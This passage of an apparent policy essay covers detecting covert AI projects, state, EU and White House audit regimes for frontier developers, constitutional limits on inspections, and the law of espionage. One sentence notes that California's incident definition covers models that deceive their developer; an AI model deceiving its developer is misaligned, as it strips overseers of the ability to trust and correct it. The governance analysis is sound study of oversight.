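Now suppose a second source is just as accurate and entirely independent of the first. Both would flag 49% of the guilty, or 24.5 suspects on average, and 1% of the innocent, or 9.5. Two alarms therefore raise the probability of guilt to about 72%. If there is only one source and it does not flag a suspect, that suspect is one of the 15 guilty people it missed or the 855 innocent people it correctly ignored, and the probability of guilt falls from 5% to about 1.7%.

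Silence is much weaker evidence if the source misses most hidden projects, and an agency could collect reports from such a source for years without learning much. Suppose the source detects only 20% of hidden projects, which might be optimistic for a cluster of eight chips, and falsely flags 10% of innocent parties. An alarm then raises the probability of a hidden project only to about 10%, and silence lowers it only to about 4.5%.

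The agencies also have to become less confident when searches find nothing. An analyst who was 90% sure in late 2002 that Iraq had banned weapons should have been 75% sure after one inspection that found nothing, 50% after a second and 25% after a third, if the inspections were independent and each was as good as the first source in the illustration. The Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004) reproduces a statement in which Lord Butler said his committee was surprised that nobody had re-evaluated the intelligence in early 2003, when UN inspections were mostly finding nothing.

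Iraq had hidden weapons from inspectors before, so some doubt about the inspections was reasonable. But an analyst who treats every empty building as proof that the weapons are well hidden can never learn from inspections that there are none.

### When two sources are really one

The jump from 27% to 72% depends on the two sources making errors independently, which they seldom do. Butler and colleagues imagine an agent who reports that a factory has started work, and a photograph that shows lorries driving around it. The agent may have based the report only on seeing the lorries, in which case the photograph doesn't independently confirm it.

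If the second source only repeats the first, the probability stays at 27%. More often, the two partly overlap. Suppose that after the first source raises an alarm, the second also raises one for 85% of guilty suspects and, because both have seen some of the same misleading evidence, for 50% of innocent ones. Two alarms would then raise the probability to only about 39%.

Sources on Iraq overlapped in several ways. Agents drew on contacts, who drew on contacts of their own. The JIC treated the reports of mobile laboratories with some caution, but became more confident when other human sources appeared to confirm them. Many foreign governments also believed that Iraq probably had the weapons or could make them. Their agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because they all knew about Iraq's past deceptions and some agencies shared their reports with each other.

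Analysts monitoring AI will have the same trouble. A rumour about a secret laboratory could appear on social media, then in a newspaper and then in a think tank's report, and an informant who had read it could repeat it to a spy. The agency would seem to have four sources. To count the independent ones, someone would need to trace each report back to the person who saw something or the machine that recorded it. But agencies hide this information, even from their own experts, to protect their sources.

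### Getting better numbers

Each figure in the illustration needs a different kind of evidence. The share of suspects with a hidden project is probably the hardest to estimate. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. It also doesn't show how many organisations would be doing the remaining research. The calculation leaves out any hidden project whose members aren't on the list of suspects.

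Exercises with planted projects could be used to estimate detection rates. The rates would need to be calculated separately for each size of project, because a single average could be misleading for a source that finds 90% of large data centres but only 5% of small clusters.

False alarms should be easier to count, but agencies rarely publish tips that led nowhere. A treaty body could record the sources and the analysts' confidence for every alarm before investigating it, then add the result. After a few years, it could check whether about 70% of the suspects that analysts had rated "70% likely" to be guilty were guilty.

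A method biologists use to count fish can also estimate how many projects nobody has found. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Suppose that whistleblowers expose 20 smuggling networks, and customs officers separately expose 15. If ten networks are on both lists, the likely total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30, and the searchers have missed about five. If only three are on both lists, the likely total is 100, and they have missed 68.

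This method also needs independent sources. If customs officers get their leads from the whistleblowers, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Both groups may also miss the best-hidden networks, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Investigators could test the method on chip smuggling, where many cases are already known, before relying on it to count secret AI laboratories.

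## What the law allows auditors to see

Auditors have so far made findings inside AI companies only because the companies let them in. No American law in force in December 2026 requires a frontier developer to admit an independent safety auditor. Illinois has passed a law that will require this from 2028. The European Union has given its own officials a right to examine models and relies on a voluntary code for most outside testing. The White House has obtained a promise from six companies.

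### State laws

California's *SB 1047* would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and to show the state's attorney general the full report on request, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *SB 53*, which he signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to describe in it how they use third parties, though a company could comply by writing that it hardly uses them.

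*Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS's comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that elsewhere, too, the strictest bills failed and milder ones that matched what companies already did became law.

SB 53 gives California some information it couldn't get by counting chips. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks of using their models internally, normally every three months. They must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and officials check what they can. After the law's first year, Ziosi and colleagues concluded that California still needed to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it received enough information about serious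 incidents.

The law's definitions help explain the second problem. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The four break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records injured nobody, and Anthropic detected no attempt at concealment, so it probably didn't have to report them.

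New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident but, like SB 53, doesn't require an audit, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as such, if that is later. The auditor must have access to everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the act. The audit report must describe any important failures to comply, assess the company's internal controls and explain the auditor's methods. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

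The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the act, which requires it to follow its own framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass. But the act also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could compare the public and private versions of a risk report, as METR did with Anthropic's. A misleading statement would not break the act if the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

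State officials may see less than the auditor. The Illinois act lets them request the audit report "with redactions", whereas SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the full text. Another clause in the Illinois act exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to get some. Companies can redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

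*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) lists skipping the audit among the violations that can lead to a fine. The maximum is $1 million the first time and $3 million if the company breaks the act again. A large frontier developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of that.

These laws also depend on compute. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of that. If a company makes a dangerous model with much less compute, neither chip counters nor the Illinois auditors will have a reason to look at it.

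Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* names Illinois, California and Virginia as the states preparing for a new auditing industry. Virginia's act, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), told a commission to study whether a framework for auditors was feasible, and to consider licensing only if it favoured such a framework. The coalition, which campaigned for some of the three states' laws, overstates the act when it writes that Virginia told the commission to recommend legislation for licensing auditors.

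| State and law | What it does | Main date |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Requires large frontier developers to have a yearly audit | 1 January 2028 |
| California, SB 813 | Tells a state agency to set criteria for approving expert auditors | 1 January 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | Creates a public register and bans unregistered auditors from certain AI audits | 1 January 2029 |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Orders a feasibility study | Report due 1 November 2026 |

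California's two laws regulate auditors but do not guarantee them work. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no company has to hire an approved auditor in order to develop or run AI in California. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register. Since the register may not open until 2029, Illinois companies may have to choose their first auditors without it.

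### Europe's right to look

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that companies offer in the EU. It places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test these models and reduce the risks, but they may do the testing themselves.

Officials can also test the models. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. It can require access to the model and its source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

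The EU's AI Office can examine a model, but nothing in the Illinois act lets a state official do so. A summary by the law firm Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), groups parts of the EU act with the disclosure laws in California and New York, and treats independent verification as Illinois's innovation. That is fair as a description of what companies must do every year, though not of officials' powers.

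The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers more routine outside testing. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the act, or show it in some other way. Those who sign the safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early for suitable evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception could matter a great deal while only a few hundred people do this work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

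### The White House accord

Meta did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026, along with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use.
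2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the teams and auditors.

The accord creates no legal duty, although President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", and its text leaves open the possibility of later laws.

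The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on boards is weaker, because each company only "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

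A company that misses these deadlines faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31 for a brief review that ends in 2028. The published commitments also set no minimum level of access, so the six audits could differ as much as METR's reviews of Anthropic have.

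The accord could still have some legal effect because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. A company that falsely advertised that it had completed an audit might break the law, though one that openly skipped the audit would not.

The government's early access to models is also voluntary. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, a draft of the June 2026 executive order proposed a 90-day review before release, but after companies objected, Trump signed a version with a 30-day review. In August officials and the major companies settled on a voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government had not published the rules.

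### Bills in Congress

Several pending bills would turn some of this into law. One is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. According to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, the original version would require annual third-party audits, direct the Commerce Department to license the auditors, and have a congressional watchdog monitor whether there were enough auditors. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill.

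The news site Transformer compared that revision with two other proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval to release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

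An older bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before release. Developers above a computing threshold would have to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

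### Secrets, contracts and liability

Even an auditor with a legal right to enter will work under a confidentiality contract, because the company's lawyers will insist on one. American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Showing the secret to an auditor who has promised not to reveal it doesn't end the protection.

The contract can also make the audit harder. Illinois lets companies forbid auditors from taking notes, making copies or removing documents, and require them to do all their reading on site. These are sensible precautions against theft, but an auditor can hardly work from memory when comparing thousands of computing jobs with a budget and a set of interviews. The act doesn't specify who decides what is "reasonably necessary" if the auditor and the company disagree.

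Regulators have their own reason to limit what they disclose. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation if it reveals trade secrets it had promised to protect. A regulator can avoid that risk by redacting generously, but the public then learns less.

An auditor's liability is less settled. A company could sue an auditor who leaked its secrets or broke the contract. Someone harmed by an AI model might find it much harder to sue an auditor who had carelessly approved the company's safeguards. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender recover money from accountants who carelessly certified a client's accounts, because accountants might then owe money to anyone who had read the accounts they certified. The court did let the lender sue for fraud. Later laws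 gave investors more rights against financial auditors, but nobody has tested how far these rules apply to auditors of AI companies.

If a lawsuit over one missed danger could ruin an auditor, few firms would do the work and their reports would be full of disclaimers, but auditors would have less reason to look closely if nobody could sue them. California has left the question of liability mostly to the courts. Under SB 813, the fact that a company was audited to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from its AI, but doesn't decide the case.

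Classified work is even harder to audit. A person needs a security clearance and an official reason to see classified information, and a private auditor or state official usually has neither. If a company adapts a model for the armed forces and runs it on a secret network, its ordinary auditors can't examine it there. The Illinois act also excludes the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk. Cleared auditors could examine classified work for the federal government, but they could publish very little of what they found.

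### When the government needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but it doesn't stop a company from inviting an auditor in. It is less clear whether the amendment applies when a law forces the company to hire the auditor. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, though it found the tests reasonable. An AI company might similarly argue that a compulsory audit is a search under the amendment.

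Government inspectors face the amendment directly, and three Supreme Court cases show roughly what they would need.

In 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector asked to look around the areas where employees worked at Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. The owner refused to let the inspector in without a warrant, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court agreed with the owner, although Congress had authorised such inspections.

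The warrant is fairly easy to get, however. The inspector needs only evidence of a particular violation or a neutral plan for choosing which businesses to visit, not evidence of a crime. A federal AI regulator that inspected every frontier developer in turn could probably satisfy a judge. For an unplanned visit based on an intelligence agency's tip, the regulator would have to show the judge some evidence, which the agency might not want to disclose.

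In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn auto junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court allowed the search because junkyards belonged to a small group of "closely regulated" businesses, whose owners can't expect much privacy. Even for these businesses, warrantless inspections must serve a substantial government interest and be necessary for the regulation to work. The law must also make clear to owners what to expect and limit when, where and what officials inspect.

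AI companies probably don't count as a "closely regulated" industry yet. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court noted that it had recognized only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, although cities had long licensed and regulated them. Frontier AI developers are subject to a few disclosure laws and don't need a licence.

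*Patel* matters even more for an auditor who wants records. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. The Court struck the rule down because it gave hoteliers no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. The city could still demand the registers with an administrative subpoena, an official order that the hotelier could challenge before complying.

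The same procedure would probably work for an AI company's computing logs, although the company could use the delay to delete them. The Court said that police who suspect a hotelier will tamper with the register can guard it until the review takes place. Logs spread over thousands of machines would be harder to guard than a paper register, so the regulator would need a copy that the company couldn't alter. The law would have to require that copy in advance.

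Congress could avoid some of these disputes by licensing frontier developers and making inspection a condition of the licence, as it has done for nuclear power. Federal agencies can also write inspection rights into their contracts to buy AI. A company that wanted neither a licence nor a contract would keep its full constitutional protection.

### How treaty inspections were made to fit

The United States has already had to reconcile foreign inspections with the Fourth Amendment. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of private chemical plants, but American courts treat the Constitution as superior to any treaty. The convention's negotiators anticipated this conflict, and its rules for challenge inspections require a host country to give the greatest access it can, taking account of its constitutional limits on searches.

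Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the government first asks the owner for consent to inspect. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials must get an administrative warrant, much like the one in *Barlow's*. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, they must get a criminal search warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause. Managed access applies once inspectors are inside.

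The act also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The convention gives hosts no such right, so using this power could put the United States in breach.

A similar law for AI would work best for declared data centres, where officials could show a judge the treaty, the list of declared sites and the inspection schedule. A challenge inspection would be harder because American officials would have to show a judge probable cause within the 24 hours that the draft treaty on superintelligence allows, perhaps using a Chinese agency's claim about an American company. If China wouldn't explain how it knew, the judge might reasonably refuse. No American judge has yet had to rule on a challenge inspection.

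### Developers that stay abroad

A Chinese developer that sells nothing in Europe or America can ignore these audit rules. The EU's act covers foreign companies, but only if they put a model on the EU market or the model's output is used there. Latham & Watkins likewise expects the Illinois act to apply to companies that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in Illinois.

Lawmakers could write a broader rule, but they couldn't enforce it abroad. A state's officials may not inspect premises in another country without that country's permission, and an American warrant has no force in China. The developer's own government may also forbid it to cooperate. China's Data Security Law, for example, bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval.

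But a government can give foreign developers a reason to accept audits. For years China kept American regulators from inspecting the Chinese firms that audited companies listed on American stock exchanges. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in those companies' shares. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and that December the American accounting board announced that it had complete access for the first time. The threat worked because the companies wanted American investors' money. A secret military project does not need investors or customers, so lawmakers could withhold only chips from it.

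### Should audits be compulsory?

Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a legislative committee that AB 1405 was "premature", according to Citizen Portal, a site that reports on public meetings. She argued that AI auditors had no objective standards, and that a register without such standards would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". Companies also object that each additional auditor could leak secrets and that different rules in each state add to the paperwork. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers even before Illinois acted.

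Bennett is right about the standards. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has agreed on such standards for frontier AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports part of her case, noting that it is still very hard to design a test of an AI system that reliably measures what the tester wants to know. Latham & Watkins add that accountants may not know enough about AI, while AI researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence.

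Supporters can reply that a compliance audit doesn't need a perfect test of safety. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, or followed its own rules for releasing a model, while experts still argue about how good the tests are. The objection about paperwork is easier to answer, because SB 813 requires California's agency to accept audits done for similar rules elsewhere when possible. The risk of leaks grows with the auditor's access, but voluntary audits carry it too.

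In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation draws a different conclusion from the shortage of auditors. It wants the government to do the checking first and gradually hand it over to approved private firms. That would avoid depending on an industry that barely exists. But the government would have to hire the same scarce experts, and its inspectors, unlike auditors invited by a company, would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment.

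Rob Eleveld of the Transparency Coalition told the same California committee that businesses couldn't work without audited accounts. The history of financial auditing supports both sides. In 1933 Congress began to require independent audits of companies that sold shares to the public, but American accountants didn't adopt general auditing standards until 1948. Between those dates, the drug company McKesson & Robbins invented about $19 million of assets, and its auditors missed the fraud partly because they hadn't visited the warehouses to count the stock. The scandal made counting stock a normal part of an audit. Illinois's first AI auditors may make equally basic mistakes, and the state will find it harder to learn from those mistakes if companies redact the reports heavily.

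## What the law allows spies to collect

A government that can't audit a foreign laboratory can still spy on it. No general treaty forbids spying in peacetime, but almost every state punishes foreign spies under its own law. An agency spying on a foreign AI project therefore has to consider international law, its own country's law and the target country's law.

### Spying between states

The best-known attempt to set out the rules for state hacking is the Tallinn Manual 2.0, published in 2017. A group of lawyers wrote it at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, the CCDCOE, and it is not legally binding. According to the CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, under Rule 32 a state's cyber espionage in peacetime "does not per se violate international law", though the method used might.

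Most of the manual's experts thought an agent who hacks a computer while in the target country violates that country's sovereignty, its exclusive right to exercise authority on its own territory. Most also thought copying data from a distance was lawful in itself, however much it hurt the victim. By that reasoning, a spy who plugs a USB stick into a server in Hangzhou breaks international law, but a colleague who copies the same files from Maryland does not. A few experts thought stealing something as dangerous as nuclear launch codes would violate sovereignty even from a distance. A state could make the same argument about the stolen weights of a model that can help design weapons.

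According to *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024), the African Union disagrees with most of the Tallinn experts and holds that spying on data stored on a state's servers violates that state's sovereignty even if it does no harm. The article points out that the general rule on sovereignty has never required harm, so the Tallinn experts need to show why hacking is different. For example, a state that sends police across a border to question a witness violates its neighbour's sovereignty even if the police do no harm.

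Britain takes nearly the opposite position. Its attorney general argued in 2018 that current law contains no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, only a ban on coercing another state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Secretly copying files doesn't coerce anyone. The essay *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* describes the wider controversy over whether sovereignty is a binding rule in its own right.

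I find the African Union's reading of the general rule more convincing, but customary international law also depends on what states do and what they believe the law requires. Many states hack each other for information, and the victims usually respond with complaints, sanctions or expulsions instead of lawsuits. This doesn't prove that the victims consider the hacking lawful, since a government that also hacks other states has a reason not to call it illegal.

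The International Court of Justice has never settled what the law allows spies to collect. In December 2013, Australian agents took documents from the Canberra office of a lawyer advising Timor-Leste in a dispute with Australia. The court provisionally ordered Australia to keep the documents sealed and not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. Australia returned the documents, and Timor-Leste dropped the case before the court gave a final ruling.

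Companies have even less protection. CCDCOE finds no general ban on economic cyber espionage, and no agreement that TRIPS, the main treaty on trade and intellectual property, protects trade secrets from foreign states. It is also unclear whether a company could sue a state that stole its secrets. The 2015 pledge between the United States and China not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain was a political promise, so it gave companies no legal protection.

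Diplomatic law sets firmer limits. Under the Vienna Convention of 1961, a host state may not enter an embassy without consent or interfere with its archives and official correspondence. Diplomats must obey the host's laws and may gather information only by lawful means. These rules would protect an embassy's reports on AI but not an AI company's servers. Intelligence officers often work abroad as diplomats, so a host that catches one recruiting a researcher can usually only expel the officer, though it can imprison the researcher.

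### Treaties that protect some spying

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tolerate some of each other's monitoring. Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and a matching clause in the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles, let each side use its own "national technical means of verification" to check the other's compliance. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's means as long as their use was "consistent with generally recognized principles of international law".

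In its letter sending the treaty to President Nixon, the Department of State (1972) said the treaty would prohibit, for example, interfering with a satellite in orbit. The two sides also agreed not to deliberately conceal things to impede monitoring, but they could continue their existing construction practices. A joint commission would consider complaints about interference.

The clause gave no protection to recruited agents, although the Soviet government had formally accepted that American satellites would collect intelligence on its missiles. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet engineer, passed radar secrets to the CIA for years, and the Soviet Union executed him in 1986 without breaching the ABM Treaty.

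The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, made the legal limits clearer by requiring national technical means to respect the sovereignty of states. An analysis of the treaty's *Article IV* lists reconnaissance satellites, ships, aircraft and ground stations among these means. A state that requests an on-site inspection may base its request on data from the treaty's own sensors and on technical information from national means, but not on a defector's story alone. China had worried that these inspections could be abused, according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*.

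If an AI treaty had the same rule, a whistleblower's report couldn't trigger an inspection until a satellite or sensor had also detected something, which might never happen with a small group working on algorithms. That would be a serious weakness, because Scher ranks whistleblowers first for finding covert projects.

The protection of satellites is still worth copying. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, barred both countries from interfering with satellite monitoring until it expired on 5 February 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) warns that if an early-warning satellite now went blind, analysts could suspect an attack. A state that suddenly lost sight of a rival's data centres might similarly suspect that the rival was rushing to build superintelligence.

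An AI agreement could protect infrared satellites and forbid builders from disguising a data centre's heat. It could also require states to cooperate with satellite monitoring. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes this for nuclear weapons, with states exposing their systems so that others can check them by satellite. For AI, a state might declare how much power each data centre will use on a given day and let others compare the figure with the heat they measure.

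Extending the protection to intercepted messages would be harder, though the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues seems to do so. If intercepts count as a legitimate way to check compliance, a developer that encrypts its messages might be guilty of deliberate concealment, even though developers need encryption to protect their weights from thieves. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States signed but never ratified, offers a narrower model. It barred each side from encrypting the signals from missile tests if this would impede verification, but didn't forbid encryption in general. An AI treaty could require unencrypted readings from agreed power meters while letting staff encrypt their messages.

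A clause like Article XII wouldn't protect hacking unless states agreed to include it. Under the African Union's view of sovereignty, hacking into a data centre to read its logs would violate international law, so the target could block it without breaching the clause.

### What American agencies may collect abroad

American agencies do most of their overseas spying under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. It lets the NSA intercept a foreign company's messages or hack its servers abroad without court approval, provided the target isn't a "US person" and the agency follows its internal rules. The order also lets the CIA recruit a foreign engineer.

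Agencies can also collect messages from foreign targets who use American services. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let them order American communications providers to hand over the messages of foreigners outside the United States, without a separate court order for each target. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). For example, agencies can obtain a Chinese engineer's messages about a training run if the engineer uses Gmail, though they may not be able to if the engineer uses WeChat.

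Section 702 expired on 12 June, but orders already in force continue until their own expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The secret court that oversees the programme had reportedly approved another year of collection in March, so agencies can continue until 17 March 2027, as Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Supporters want to attach renewal to the annual defence bill, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Congress hadn't settled the matter by late November.

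If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need an individual court order for each target whose messages they want to collect inside the United States. To get one, they will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A Chinese military laboratory would easily qualify, but a private company such as DeepSeek might not unless the agency could show that the Chinese government directed and controlled it. Agencies could still spy on the company from abroad under Executive Order 12333, but they would lose an easy way to get its messages from American providers.

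Section 702 also matters for cloud computing. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of which businesses the government could order to help with surveillance, reportedly mainly because of data centres. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, complained in testimony that the new definition covered "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations. If Congress restores the wider definition, an agency might learn about a foreign project from the owner of the chips that the project rents.

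President Biden's Executive Order 14086, issued in 2022, limits the purposes for which agencies may use signals intelligence, which includes intercepted messages. They may collect foreign companies' trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or of its allies and partners. They may not collect them to give American companies a competitive advantage.

Suppose the NSA copies a Chinese company's description of a new training method. The order allows this if analysts want to know whether the method makes a dangerous model possible, but forbids it if they want to help an American company catch up. The two operations could look identical to the Chinese company, and an outsider could tell them apart only by learning what the agency did with the file. The CIA's briefings to AI companies make them even harder to tell apart. The restriction applies only to signals intelligence,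 so other rules would cover a recruited engineer who photographed the same document.

### When the dangerous project is at home

American agencies lose most of these powers when the project belongs to an American company. A company incorporated in the United States is normally a US person with Fourth Amendment protection. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) that the amendment didn't apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without a warrant. By the same reasoning, the amendment doesn't protect a Chinese laboratory in China.

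Many of the domestic limits are a response to past abuses. In the 1970s congressional investigators found that the NSA had collected Americans' telegrams for decades and that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War. Congress passed FISA in 1978. The CIA has no police powers or internal security role, and Executive Order 12333 bars agencies from gathering foreign intelligence in order to learn about Americans' domestic activities. The order also bars them from asking an ally to do what it forbids them to do.

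The FBI can investigate an American company, but it normally needs a judge to find probable cause of a serious crime, or of a link to a foreign power, before it can tap the company's communications. A company that secretly trains a dangerous model for its own use may not have committed a crime or dealt with a foreign government. American agencies may therefore find it legally easier to read the messages of a laboratory in Hangzhou than those of one in San Francisco, even if the San Francisco project is more dangerous. To monitor the American project, the government has to rely mainly on the company's disclosures, on whistleblowers and on inspections, which may also need warrants.

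The protection has some gaps. If an American engineer emails a foreign target, agencies may collect her messages too. FBI staff can then search the Section 702 database for her name without a warrant, although FBI searches for Americans' information fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Agencies can also buy personal data, such as phone locations, from commercial brokers. More than 25 civil society groups asked Congress in November to require warrants for the searches and to stop the purchases.

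These groups are worried about the kind of surveillance that some monitoring of AI researchers would require. If an agency bought location data to see which engineers had started visiting an unmarked building, it might find a secret project, but it would also learn which of them visited a clinic, a church or a journalist.

### Risks for sources, researchers and firms

An operation that is lawful for the agency may still be a serious crime for the person who helps it. China revised its Counter-Espionage Law in 2023 to cover the theft or illegal provision of state secrets and of other documents, data and materials related to "national security and interests", a phrase the law doesn't define. Officers can search a suspect's electronic devices, and the authorities can stop the suspect from leaving the country. The most serious espionage offences can carry the death penalty under China's criminal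 law.

A research plan at a Chinese AI company could easily count as material related to national interests, even if nobody had marked it secret. A researcher might not know in advance whether a frank conversation with a foreign colleague was legal. This uncertainty should make her more careful with spies, but also with foreign academics who want to compare safety methods.

The risk extends to firms that check companies' owners and business partners. In March 2023, before the revised law took effect, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of the American firm Mintz Group and detained five local employees. They later fined the firm about $1.5 million for doing statistical investigations without approval. In May officers raided Capvision, a consultancy that connects clients with industry experts.

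These cases could also weaken chip controls. Overseas data centres that have to identify their Chinese customers' end users may need someone in China to search company records and interview people who know the business, the sort of work that put Mintz's staff at risk. Research using public sources has also become harder. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, restricted foreign access to some of its collections, including dissertations and conference papers. CSET's analysts need these collections to map Chinese AI.

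The United States punishes the theft of AI secrets under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. A person who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can get up to 15 years in prison, and ordinary commercial theft carries up to 10. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. He was involved with technology companies in China when he copied files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them.

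American law sets clearer limits for researchers and investigators than Chinese law does. A firm may study public records, take apart a product it has bought or work out a competitor's method independently. But innocent people can still suffer. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after several cases against academics collapsed and critics accused it of treating people of Chinese descent with suspicion.

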